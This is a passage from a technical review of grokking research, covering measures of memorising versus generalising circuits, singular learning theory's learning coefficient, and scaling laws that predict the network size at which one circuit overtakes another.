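| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 passes, the ordinary losses barely moved while the training answers came to depend on a different circuit. The rise in excluded loss is the clearest sign of this. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss on the training data only slightly at the end of the first phase, but by a lot at the end of the second.

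Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the finished network depended on these waves. Removing all other frequencies from the logits reduced the loss by 70%, so the remaining traces of other components were slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions through which the hidden units produce the waves raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended both losses from modular addition to other group operations and found the same phases, with some overlap between them. The method still depends on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports that researchers usually derive a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures explain a transition but can't predict when one will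 happen.

### The trigonometric projection and its flaws

Restricted loss is awkward for comparing networks because different seeds can produce different key frequencies. Varma and colleagues avoid this problem by including all 56. They take the logit for every combination of two inputs and an answer, which gives 113³ or about 1.44 million numbers, and find the part that is a sum of the waves

cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

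with one wave for each frequency. This trigonometric part was their measure of the generalising circuit in the grokking run described earlier. If the logits were random, only about 0.004% of their squared norm would fall in the trigonometric part, so a large share there is unlikely to be chance.

Varma and colleagues call this an imperfect proxy and list its flaws. The most serious is that the two circuits overlap on training questions. For example, a purely memorising network might give the right answer a logit of 1 on a random 30% of the table and give zero everywhere else. The projection would assign about 0.30 of that logit to the generalising circuit, because even a random sample of right answers partly matches the waves. Comparing the score with that of a purely memorising network trained on the same questions would correct for this.

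The overlap can also make the memorising circuit's estimated contribution negative. Varma and colleagues saw large negative values on training questions in networks that semi-grokked. The score also uses only the right answer's logit, even though the loss depends on how far this logit is above the others.

They also had no description of the memorising algorithm, so they had to assume that whatever didn't match the waves was memorisation. That assumption would give the wrong result for Pizza. In an exact Pizza network, the waves account for about 81% of the logits' squared norm, or 90% of the norm, so the projection would show some memorisation in a network that has memorised nothing. The network would also fall short of the 95% that Varma and colleagues required of purely generalising networks.

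In a sweep across widths, a switch from Clock to Pizza would then look like a slight weakening of the generalising circuit. Any measure based on a single algorithm has this problem, because it can show that the algorithm has faded but not what replaced it. One remedy is to use scores that distinguish between the candidate algorithms, such as Zhong and colleagues' gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. But most of their networks did not have circular embeddings, so even these two scores can leave many networks unclassified.

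### Measures that need no known algorithm

Some researchers try to detect a change without first working out what the network computes. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) count how many different linear functions a network needs. They take the first hidden layer's activity for two inputs, move in a straight line from one to the other, and check whether the output also follows a straight line. If it does, the two inputs probably share a linear function. They repeat this for many pairs to build a similarity matrix, then use the spread of its eigenvalues to estimate the number of groups of inputs that share a function. For example, three equal groups with perfect similarity within each group and none between them give an estimate of 3.

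The linear mapping number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation in three tasks. In one of them, the network compared two five-digit binary numbers and reported which digits differed. After the network had generalised, its linear mapping number rose from about 15 to about 20, then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network moved between two correct solutions. One distinguishes all four possible pairs of digits at each position, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), which gives 20 cases across the five positions. The other treats (0,1) and (1,0) as the same case, which gives 15.

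The norm of the weights did not reveal this change. If the interpretation is right, a measure detected a silent switch without knowledge of either algorithm. However, the evidence is mainly that two numbers match their expected values, and Liu and colleagues left examining the mechanism to later work.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures a network's complexity by how far it can be compressed when some loss of detail is acceptable. Complexity rose as networks memorised and fell as they generalised. It stayed high in a network without regularisation, which never generalised. The learning coefficient is another measure of complexity, with a more developed theory behind it. All such measures might miss a switch between two different mechanisms that are equally complex.

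*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) uses a measure called O-information to study how groups of hidden units share information. Information is redundant if several units carry it, and synergistic if it is available only from the units together. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a third person records whether the results match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the remaining one. O-information is −1 bit in this case, which indicates synergy. For three copies of one coin toss, it is +1 bit, which indicates redundancy.

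Clauw and colleagues measured synergy in networks with 250 hidden units that learned addition modulo 97, after sorting the units into ten groups. With a weight decay of 0.1 or 2, synergy peaked early and the networks later grokked. With a weight decay of 10 or 50, synergy was lower and the networks did not grok. The researchers suggest that an early peak could predict grokking, but say that this needs more models and statistical tests. Their caution is justified, because they used five seeds per setting and the higher weight decays may have been too strong for the networks to learn anything.

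They also trained the most synergistic groups of units by themselves, and these learned the task. The remaining units often did nearly as well, so it is doubtful that the measure had located a particular circuit. Interest in the approach has continued, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for a related standard. For now, algorithm-free measures are most useful for detecting the width or training step at which something changed. Finding out what changed still requires looking inside the network.

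### Comparing networks of different widths

Researchers designed nearly all of these measures to follow one network through training. The units stay the same throughout, and the finished network serves as a template for comparing earlier stages. Networks of different widths, however, share no units and may use different frequencies. A measure can also depend on width. If Clauw and colleagues sorted 1,000 units into ten groups, rather than 250 units, each group would be four times as large, and the synergy might change even if the algorithm did not. They say they have yet to vary width and depth.

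Scores based on logits transfer more easily across widths, because every network that adds modulo 113 answers the same questions with one logit for each of the same 113 possible answers. These scores include the trigonometric projection, distance irrelevance and restricted loss (with the key frequencies found separately for each network). They still need to be checked at each width, since wider networks may produce larger logits or approximate the same waves more closely.

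Song and Ye swept width with ten seeds at each combination of width and modulus, but they inferred what the networks had learned from the timing of training and validation accuracy. They reported the shortest delay among the ten seeds because they wanted the size at which every run groks. If 7% of the networks at some width generalise without delay, there is about an even chance that at least one of the ten does, which would make the reported delay zero. Their threshold is therefore well above the width at which half of the networks grok, unless the share that grok rises very steeply with width.

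### How to run a width sweep

None of the sweeps described so far combines everything needed to establish a silent switch. A suitable procedure would have five steps:

1. *Train many seeds at each width.* Use the same data throughout, and continue until the mechanism scores stop changing as well as the loss. Ten seeds leave a 35% chance of missing a mechanism that 10% of networks use, while with 80 seeds the chance is about 0.02%. With 80 seeds, an observed share of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.
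2. *Score every network for each candidate mechanism.* Calibrate the scores on reference networks that are known to use one mechanism. Keep a separate category for networks that match no candidate, so that a high score for memorisation doesn't simply mean "something else".
3. *Remove each mechanism in turn.* A visible pattern may do little work. In one Pizza network, three of the six circles in the embeddings gave only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. The main network of Nanda and colleagues had six prominent frequencies in its embeddings but used only five of them later on. After each removal, measure the loss as well as the accuracy, because either mechanism may be sufficient alone. In the mixture of 5 and 4 units above, removing either circuit leaves training accuracy at 100%, but the training loss rises from 0.014 to about 0.56 or 1.12.
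4. *Test inputs on which the candidates disagree.* For grammar, these are sentences where the two rules produce different questions. Clock and Pizza never disagree about the answer, so a researcher has to weaken the network first, for example by removing all but one circle, which harms the two methods differently.
5. *Report the whole distribution at each width.* Show every network's scores and the share that uses each mechanism. Hartigan's dip test, which Zhao and colleagues used, measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with a single peak. It can help to distinguish two clusters from one broad one. A drifting mixture would instead appear as a single cluster that moves with width.

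The fifth step gives two capacities: the smallest width at which the second mechanism appears, and the width at which half of the networks use it. The crossover capacity is closer to the second. The first is an upper limit on the capacity the mechanism requires, and more seeds or a better training method might lower this limit.

The work is feasible for small networks. Zhao and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on the counting task, with 250 seeds at each of eight widths. Each run took at most about two hours on one graphics processor, so the total was at most about 4,000 hours. Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would take far too much computing time, so Zhao and colleagues reset a few layers of an existing model instead.

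## The learning coefficient as a measure of cost and a detector of switches

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe built with tools from algebraic geometry. Researchers can estimate it without knowing which algorithm a network uses, so it can help detect a switch. It also appears in the theory's formula for which of two solutions should dominate when both fit the data, so it is a possible measure of a circuit's cost, alongside parameter norm.

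### Many weights, one function

A network's weights can often change a good deal without changing what the network computes. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output the same. If the weights out of a unit are zero, the weights into it can take any values. Statisticians call models with this kind of freedom singular.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much of this freedom there is around a solution. The nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the solution's own form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate this with two losses that depend on two weights. For *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, the area is proportional to ε<sup>1/4</sup>,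 so λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 divides the first area by 10,000 but the second by only 10.

A lower λ therefore means more nearby settings work almost as well. If all *d* weights of a model matter independently, λ is *d*/2; otherwise it is lower. The coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small ε is halved.

### When one solution overtakes another

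A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights. Each training example then multiplies a setting's probability by the probability that the setting gives to the right answer. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior. The free energy *F* of a solution is minus the logarithm of the total weight that the posterior, before rescaling, puts on its neighbourhood. A lower free energy means a higher probability. With *n* training examples and an average loss of *L*,

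*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*.

Suppose one solution's loss is 0.001 higher than another's, but its λ is 20 lower. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts 184, so this simpler solution has the lower free energy. With a million examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 and the lower λ subtracts 276, so the more complex solution's free energy is lower. The two are equal when 0.001*n* = 20 log *n*, at about 250,000 examples.

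If the two losses are equal, the *nL* terms cancel and the solution with the lower λ is favored at every *n*, so more data can't cause a switch. In this approximation, added capacity can cause one only by reversing the order of the two coefficients. Suppose that at width *d* one mechanism has λ = 50 + 0.1*d* and another has λ = 20 + 0.2*d*. The coefficients are equal at a width of 300. The odds between two equally accurate solutions are *n* to the power of the difference in λ, so with 10,000 examples they go from 10,000 to 1 for the second mechanism at width 290 to 10,000 to 1 for the first at width 310. The favored mechanism would change abruptly even though both coefficients change smoothly, and the switch would not show up in the loss.

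The losses don't have to be exactly equal. The fivefold difference in loss mentioned earlier, between the main network of Nanda and colleagues and an idealised version of it, was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Over 3,830 training examples, this changes *F* by less than 0.001, whereas a difference of 0.5 in λ changes it by about 4. Clock and Pizza networks with losses this low would count as equally accurate, so their coefficients would determine which is favoured.

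However, the formula for *F* leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log *n*. With a Gaussian prior, which has the same form as weight decay, one of these terms is the squared parameter norm divided by twice the prior's variance. If that variance is 1 and there are 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ has the same effect on *F* as a difference of about 18 in the squared norm. Capacity could therefore also cause a silent switch by changing the norms the circuits need, even if the order of their coefficients stayed the same.

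### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of λ are known for very few kinds of network. Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ for one particular solution, from how much the loss rises when the weights move around near that solution:

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of samples near the solution − loss of the solution), with β = 1/log *n*.

With 10,000 examples, *n*β is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.05 in the loss gives an estimate of about 54.

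The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at the solution and takes repeated steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, a pull back towards the solution and some random noise. The researcher discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step, so the method can handle large networks.

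Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no activation function and whose exact coefficients are known. It was accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Estimates for ordinary networks can't be checked against known values, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing values only between models in the same setting.

The tests in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) were less reassuring. One used a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and *r* hidden units. The network has 200*r* weights, but moving them along *r*² of the directions in weight space doesn't change the output, so the learning coefficient λ should be (200*r* − *r*²)/2. The estimates followed a curve of the right shape, but the curve's coefficients were about 13% too small.

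In another test, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, for which λ should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. A likely reason is that high powers of small numbers are tiny (0.5<sup>100</sup> is about 10⁻³⁰), so the sampler can change the coefficients of those terms without visibly affecting the loss. The estimator measures freedom at the scale that the sampler explores, while λ is defined for an ε that shrinks to zero. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials can give the same function on a short interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, however short.

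The settings determine that scale. Consider a direction in which moving a distance *x* raises the loss by *hx*²/2. It should add 1/2 to λ. If γ is the strength of the pull towards the solution, and the sampler works perfectly, it adds only

½ × *n*βh/(*n*βh + γ).

With γ = 5 and *h* = 1/6, this is 0.25 if *n*β is 30 and 0.42 if *n*β is 160. Both values of *n*β are realistic. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* used *n*β = 30 and γ = 5 with about 1,124 training examples, for which the standard formula gives *n*β = 160. Lakkapragada studied the same arithmetic task with a step size 30 times larger, so the two studies' values are not comparable.

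Even the exact coefficient depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients in it. With the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, for instance, a small circle around the point (0, 1) gives λ = 1/2. A circle with a radius above 1 also includes points where *w*₂ = 0, and λ drops to 1/4.

### Polygons in a toy model

The free-energy formula has passed at least one quantitative test. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) studies a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Only one input is active at a time. Superposition means storing more features than there are hidden units, and the network does this by giving each input it represents its own direction in a plane. The best arrangements are regular polygons.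 A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon represents five and ignores the sixth.

The network has two weights and a bias for each input, 18 parameters in total. Rotating a hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that do and gives λ = 8.5. In a pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored input can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and gives λ = 7. The pentagon is simpler but has a higher loss, 0.0687 compared with 0.0482.

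These values alone put the crossing at about 445 examples. The hexagon also has larger weights, and when Chen and colleagues included the resulting prior term, the prediction rose to 601. They then sampled from the posterior with ten datasets at each size, and the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The slower-growing terms therefore matter at this scale.

Ordinary training, by contrast, can evidently leave a network in a much less probable solution if the way to the better one is hard to find. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting them near four-sided solutions so that they would pass through several arrangements. Whenever the loss dropped from one plateau to another, the estimated coefficient rose. But they never saw a network go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although by the formula the odds in favour of the hexagon with that many examples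 are about 1,700 to 1.

Chen and colleagues make the weaker proposal that whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, a growing dataset would move the posterior the same way. Their calculations support this for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two. None of these transitions was silent, since all of them lowered the loss.

### Memorising and generalising in modular addition

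In modular addition, the memorising and generalising solutions both have a training loss close to zero, so the theory favours whichever has the lower λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* uses this to explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. Its networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 units with quadratic activations and were trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53. The results were averaged over 100 seeds, and λ was estimated from the training data alone.

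The coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, although training accuracy hardly changed. It kept falling for a while after validation accuracy levelled off. During this last stage, the average curvature of the loss began to rise, though it had followed the coefficient until then. The paper suggests that weight decay was still simplifying the network without changing its answers. That would be a silent change, but the paper did not examine the networks' internals to check whether one circuit had replaced another.

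These measurements fit the explanation better than the paper's own formulas do. For the generalising solution, the general formula is λ = *K*(3*p* − 1)/2, where *K* is the width and *p* the modulus. With *K* = 1,024 and *p* = 53, λ is 80,896, or half the number of parameters minus a small correction for rescaling each unit. The paper's value for the memorising solution is between about 2,800 and 27,100, so the formulas put the two solutions in the wrong order.

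According to the paper, the generalising value would be lower if the network used fewer distinct units than it has. The network would have to use fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 units for that value to fall below even the upper end of the memorising range. A fair comparison would also count the same weights for both solutions, but the memorising value treats the hidden weights as fixed and counts only the output weights.

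Lakkapragada asked whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on the same task, and 168 of them grokked. For each of these, he estimated λ before and after grokking, then compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the delay. The two were related in the direction he expected, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in the delay. He repeated the test with 60 networks of the kind Chen and colleagues studied, and in these even the direction of the relationship depended on how he identified the transitions.

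A weak relationship isn't surprising. Lakkapragada took his hypothesis from the theory of chemical reaction rates, in which a reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier between two states as well as the difference in energy between them. He did not measure the barriers and leaves that to future work.

He also reports an exception to the idea that memorising solutions have higher coefficients. In an unpublished test on a wave-shaped function, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower coefficient than a linear model built from the correct waves. The two models had different architectures, and the wide network had many more redundant weights. The solution with the lower λ is the one whose weights can change more without raising the loss much, and it need not be the one that generalises.

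### When the coefficient moves and the loss barely does

It is easy to find networks with the same training loss but different λ. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero, but those with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower λ. They also had higher test accuracy, so that alone would have been enough to tell the networks apart.

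Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied something closer to a silent change within a single network. They tracked λ while training two small transformers: a language model with about 3 million parameters, and a model with about 50,000 that did the in-context regression task described earlier. They divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off.

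The language model first learned which word fragment tends to follow which, then learned common longer sequences, and then formed an induction circuit. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts that the same fragment will follow it again. It needs attention heads in two layers. The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the first-layer heads were forming. The second-layer heads developed only in the next stage, when in-context learning improved. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why the coefficient fell, but suggest that interactions between heads may be involved.

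In the regression model, λ fell much further, between steps 40,000 and 320,000. The model had already learned to use the examples in its input. Its loss was still falling slightly as its predictions on typical sequences improved, but its predictions on sequences with unusually large inputs got worse. Many of the weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero, so its predictions came to depend on a handful of internal directions. Hoogland and colleagues think this partly explains the fall in λ, because the weights connected to the other directions no longer mattered.

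This is the best evidence so far that the coefficient can detect a reorganisation that barely shows in ordinary loss curves. The change was also visible in the errors on unusual inputs, but a researcher would have had to know to look there. It's less clear that a new circuit took over, because the same regression procedure may have come to use fewer directions.

The coefficient can't answer that question because it is a single number for the whole network. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes to produce separate stages, and they found no significant change in behaviour or structure in the last stage of either model.

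### Training is not Bayesian sampling

The free-energy formula describes a posterior over weights, but training follows a single path through them. Noisy training can approximate sampling from a posterior, as in the phase-transition theory of Rubin and colleagues, but only if it lasts long enough for the network to move between solutions. The network may not do so, as with the pentagons that never became hexagons.

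Delayed generalisation doesn't require noise. Gning and Dohmatob's model groks under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no randomness. The delay comes from the slow growth of the core feature, and the learning coefficient λ doesn't measure this growth. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* accordingly uses λ only to identify which solution is statistically preferred, and treats the timing of the switch as a matter of training dynamics.

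As a dataset grows, the formula normally predicts moves to solutions with lower loss and higher λ, as in the toy model. In grokking and in the later stages of the regression transformer, however, λ falls while the dataset or data source stays the same. A fall in λ at constant loss lowers the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

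### Comparing networks of different widths

*A Basin-Selection Perspective* is the only one of these studies that varied width systematically. It plotted λ throughout training for several widths and found the same link between λ and generalisation at each. The final λ grew in proportion to width. The paper infers that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with redundant units added, since λ should then be much lower than the proportional trend.

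That inference requires comparable estimates, which fixed sampler settings don't guarantee. If a wider network spreads the same computation over more weights, the loss may curve less in each direction. The sampler would then undercount those directions more than in a narrow network, by the formula above. The same noise in every weight also moves a wider network further in total, which may take it out of the region where the estimate is reliable.

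Premise 3 requires comparing two mechanisms at the same width, and repeating the comparison at several widths. If the estimator is off by the same factor for both, the error can't change which coefficient is lower. No study appears to have made this comparison, either for memorising and generalising circuits or for Clock and Pizza. Comparing the peak with the final value in the width experiment is only a rough substitute, since a network at the peak may already contain part of the generalising circuit. Training separate networks on random answers, as Varma and colleagues did to measure norms, would give a cleaner value for memorisation.

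## Predicting the capacity at which one circuit overtakes another

One circuit can overtake another by becoming either the one the network learns first or the one it keeps at the end of training. These two changes can happen at very different capacities, and one can happen without the other.

The two senses also need different measurements. Researchers need to know how long each circuit takes to form to predict which comes first. To predict which one lasts, they need a measure of complexity, such as parameter norm or the learning coefficient, and some reason to think that training can move the network from one circuit to the other. Most quantitative work on prediction concerns the first sense.

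### Timing memorisation and generalisation

Song and Ye made the most detailed attempt to predict the size at which networks begin to memorise before they generalise. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table modulo *p*, for ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten seeds at each width.

An obvious guess is the size at which a network can store all its training answers, which for *p* = 113 is about 55,000 parameters (43,300 bits at 0.785 bits per parameter). But considerably larger networks still generalised without delay, so Song and Ye measured speed as well as storage:

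- The memorisation time, *T*<sub>mem</sub>, is the number of epochs (passes through the data) that a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. The random dataset has as many examples as the real training set.
- The generalisation time, *T*<sub>gen</sub>, is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% validation accuracy on the real task.

Random labels isolate memorisation, but Song and Ye had no equivalent way to isolate generalisation. They acknowledge that a network may memorise some answers while learning the rule.

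The memorisation times for all ten primes fell roughly on one curve when Song and Ye plotted them against the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. This fraction is *K*/(*CP*), where *K* is the size of the dataset in bits, *C* is 0.785 and *P* now stands for the number of parameters instead of the parameter norm. They fitted two laws:

*T*<sub>mem</sub> = *B* e<sup>γ*K*/(*CP*)</sup> and *T*<sub>gen</sub> = *A* *p*<sup>*a*</sup> *P*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

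with *B* ≈ 2.94, γ ≈ 15.5, *A* ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸, *a* ≈ −0.452 and *b* ≈ 1.11. Each law accounts for about 87% of the variation in the logarithm of the times.

Song and Ye suggest that the exponential arises because an update that helps with one example disturbs others that depend on the same weights. Suppose that protecting each stored example rules out *c* of the *P* directions in which the weights can move, and that these directions are random. Each example leaves an average of 1 − *c*/*P* of the update's squared length, and *n* examples leave about e<sup>−*nc*/*P*</sup>. With *c* = 114, one for each wrong answer, and 6,328 examples, about 5% of the squared length remains in a network of 243,000 parameters and about 24% in one of 500,000. They made this comparison after seeing the data and have not measured how many directions real examples rule out, so the argument makes the exponential plausible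 but does not derive it. They also have no derivation of the exponent *b*.

### The crossing for the modulus 113

For *p* = 113, γ*K*/*C* is about 855,000 and *Ap*<sup>*a*</sup> is about 9.47 × 10⁷. The laws become *T*<sub>mem</sub> = 2.94 e<sup>855,000/*P*</sup> and *T*<sub>gen</sub> = 9.47 × 10⁷/*P*<sup>1.11</sup>, which give these times:

| Parameters | Width | Memorisation time (epochs) | Generalisation time (epochs) |
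|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 65 | 880 | 170 |
| 243,000 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| 770,000 | 151 | 9 | 28 |
| 5.0 million | 392 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The first crossing comes at about 243,000 parameters, more than four times the number a network needs to store the answers. Around that size, doubling the number of parameters divides the memorisation time by about 5.8 and the generalisation time by about 2.2. The two speeds change at different rates and their order reverses, which is premise 3 in the learned-first sense.

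The second crossing, at about 5 million parameters, is probably an artefact. The formula for memorisation time can't fall below 2.94 epochs, but the formula for generalisation time has no minimum, so the generalisation curve must eventually drop below the memorisation curve. Song and Ye fitted both formulas to networks whose data would fill at least 22% of their capacity. At *p* = 113, those networks have up to about 250,000 parameters, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. Song and Ye do not claim to have found the second crossing in real networks.

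Other evidence suggests that generalisation time levels off in wide networks. Parameter count grows roughly with the square of width, so an exponent of −1.11 for parameters means about −2.2 for width. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports a much weaker width exponent of −0.27, although its networks had no attention and most settings used one seed. But Song and Ye also trained one transformer at each of four widths from 64 to 512, and got an exponent of about −0.12. If generalisation time levels off, memorisation could stay ahead in large networks and the second crossing might not exist.

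### How well the crossing matches the observed onset

Song and Ye defined the onset of consistent grokking as the smallest size at which all ten networks reach 99% training accuracy before 98% validation accuracy. They compared this onset with the crossing of the measured curves, without using the fitted laws. Across the ten primes, the onset and the crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988, and the onset was typically about 32% below the crossing.

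The fitted laws are less accurate and typically predict the crossing at nearly twice the observed onset. For *p* = 113, all ten networks already had a delay at a width of 62, or about 138,000 parameters, compared with the 243,000 in the table.

Almost any estimate based on the size of the dataset would rise with the prime, as the onset does, so a rank correlation of 0.988 is not strong evidence on its own. A better test is whether the crossing helps to predict the onset once the prime is known, and it did. The crossing also improved on an estimate from storage capacity alone, and adding the prime to the crossing gave no detectable improvement. However, these comparisons measure how well each model fits the same ten points, not how well it predicts new ones.

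The crossing and the onset are also not independent, because both depend on when the same networks reached high validation accuracy. Only the memorisation times come from separate runs. Measuring the crossing directly requires training networks on both sides of it, which already reveals the onset.

"Grokking" also covers very short delays here. At *p* = 113 and a width of 62, the shortest delay was 2 epochs, or about 26 updates, compared with hundreds of thousands of updates in the best-known run of Power and colleagues. The method of measurement matters for delays this short. Song and Ye measured training accuracy during each epoch with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals, and validation accuracy afterwards without it. When they instead measured accuracy on random labels without dropout at the end of each epoch, memorisation appeared 2 to 14 times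 faster. Dividing *T*<sub>mem</sub> by 2 in the formulas above moves the crossing from 243,000 parameters to about 191,000, and dividing it by 14 moves it to about 124,000. The observed onset would move too, because it relies on the same kind of training accuracy.

Song and Ye then varied the training settings and the task, using four or five seeds and five or six primes for each setting. In many cases they couldn't locate both the crossing and the onset:

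| What varied | Cases with both sizes located | Typical onset relative to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 10 of 10 | 32% below |
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 63% below |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 26% below |
| Share of the table used for training | 14 of 25 | 43% below |
| Addition instead of division | 5 of 5 | 59% below |
| Multiplication instead of division | 5 of 5 | 60% below |
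| Scale of the initial weights | 5 of 15 | 27% below |
| Number of layers | 2 of 25 | Too few to tell |

The gap varies too much between settings for a correction factor from one to work in another. The results for depth and initialisation are inconclusive. In the experiments on weight decay, learning rate, addition and multiplication, adding the crossing to a model that already included the prime and the setting gave no detectable improvement, but it did help when the share of training data varied. Both sizes could be located in two of the six cases without weight decay, so one circuit can evidently overtake another in speed even when no explicit penalty favours the more efficient one.

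Batch size also affects the exponent γ, which fell from about 17.6 to 7.2 in a separate analysis when Song and Ye used the whole training set for each update instead of batches of 512. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the weight-update rule affected how many neurons carried the same periodic algorithm for modular addition, while the random seed had little effect. A prediction from small networks is therefore useful only for larger networks trained in the same way.

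### The predicted limit on grokking

Under the fitted laws, the ratio *T*<sub>gen</sub>/*T*<sub>mem</sub> for a given prime peaks at an intermediate network size, where *P* = γ*K*/(*bC*). At *p* = 113 the peak is about 3.1, at 770,000 parameters. A larger prime means more answers to memorise, so the peak falls to about 1.7 at *p* = 139. It reaches 1 near *p* = 168, at about 1.8 million parameters (Song and Ye give the limit as 167.89, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193). For larger primes, the laws imply that generalising is faster than memorising at every size and that no network should consistently grok.

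Song and Ye checked this with ten seeds per width at larger primes. Consistent grokking became rarer, and it was absent at every width they tried for 193, 197 and 199. But it occurred in five cases beyond the predicted limit: three at *p* = 173, one at 181 and one at 191. They also measured memorisation and generalisation times directly for six primes from 173 to 197, using five seeds per width. The curves crossed for all six, although the fitted laws imply no crossing. Song and Ye call these extrapolation failures. Such failures would be expected if generalisation time levels off in wide networks, because memorisation can then remain faster at sizes where the fitted law implies that generalisation catches up.

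The apparent disappearance of grokking also depends on the number of seeds. At *p* = 197 and a width of 316, eight of ten networks had a delay of one or two epochs and the other two had none, which does not count as consistent grokking. With only five networks per width, Song and Ye found an onset at this size.

Even if the general trend is right, the exact limit is also unreliable because it depends on which networks are used to fit the memorisation law. Song and Ye also fitted the law to their full range of networks, including those with capacity to spare, and obtained *T*<sub>mem</sub> ≈ 12.1 e<sup>11.1*K*/(*CP*)</sup>. Combining this fit with the same law for generalisation time changes the limit from 168 to about 117, which is too low, because they observed onsets for all their primes up to 139.

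A prediction about the amount of data was more accurate. Training on a smaller share of the table leaves less to memorise, so grokking should return at *p* = 197. It did, starting at about 760,000 parameters when the networks trained on 40% of the table, 210,000 at 30% and 110,000 at 25%.

### Which circuit comes first and which one stays

The networks on both sides of the crossing end up generalising, so the laws predict the order of learning, not a change in the final mechanism. That order could affect the final circuit only if training stopped early. At *p* = 113, for example, the formulas predict that a network of 500,000 parameters memorises after 16 epochs and generalises after 45, so it would still be memorising if training stopped after 30.

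Even the order of learning is less clear-cut than the two times suggest. Division modulo a prime has its own kind of wave, which appears when the nonzero numbers are arranged as successive powers of a suitable number. Song and Ye tracked these waves in one network of width 128 at *p* = 113. By epoch 40, the waves that the network eventually relied on had at least twice the share of the total strength that they would have had if all the waves were equally strong. Training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and validation accuracy did so at epoch 95. The generalising circuit was therefore already forming while the network was still learning its training answers.

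Song and Ye confirmed that these waves matter in ten networks of the same width. Removing the strongest four to nine waves from the output weights lowered the median accuracy on the whole table from 99.5% to 53%, while keeping only those waves preserved 94%. They did not repeat the test in networks below the crossing. Those networks might use the same generalising circuit or a different one, and accuracy and learning time would not distinguish between the two possibilities.

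### Other ways to predict a crossover

The most direct way to predict which circuit a network keeps is to measure the efficiency curves of Varma and colleagues at several small widths, then extrapolate to the width at which the two circuits' norms are equal.

Small measurement errors could have a large effect on such a prediction. Suppose the ratio of the memorising norm to the generalising norm is 0.70 at width 32 and 0.80 at width 64, and grows by the same factor with each doubling of width. It then reaches 1 at a width of about 204. If the true ratio at width 64 were 0.76, the crossing would be at about 650, and if it were 0.84, at about 120. A 5% error in one measurement can therefore change the predicted width by a factor of three. In Song and Ye's experiments, the learning times diverge much faster around the crossing, so doubling either of them moves the crossing by less than half.

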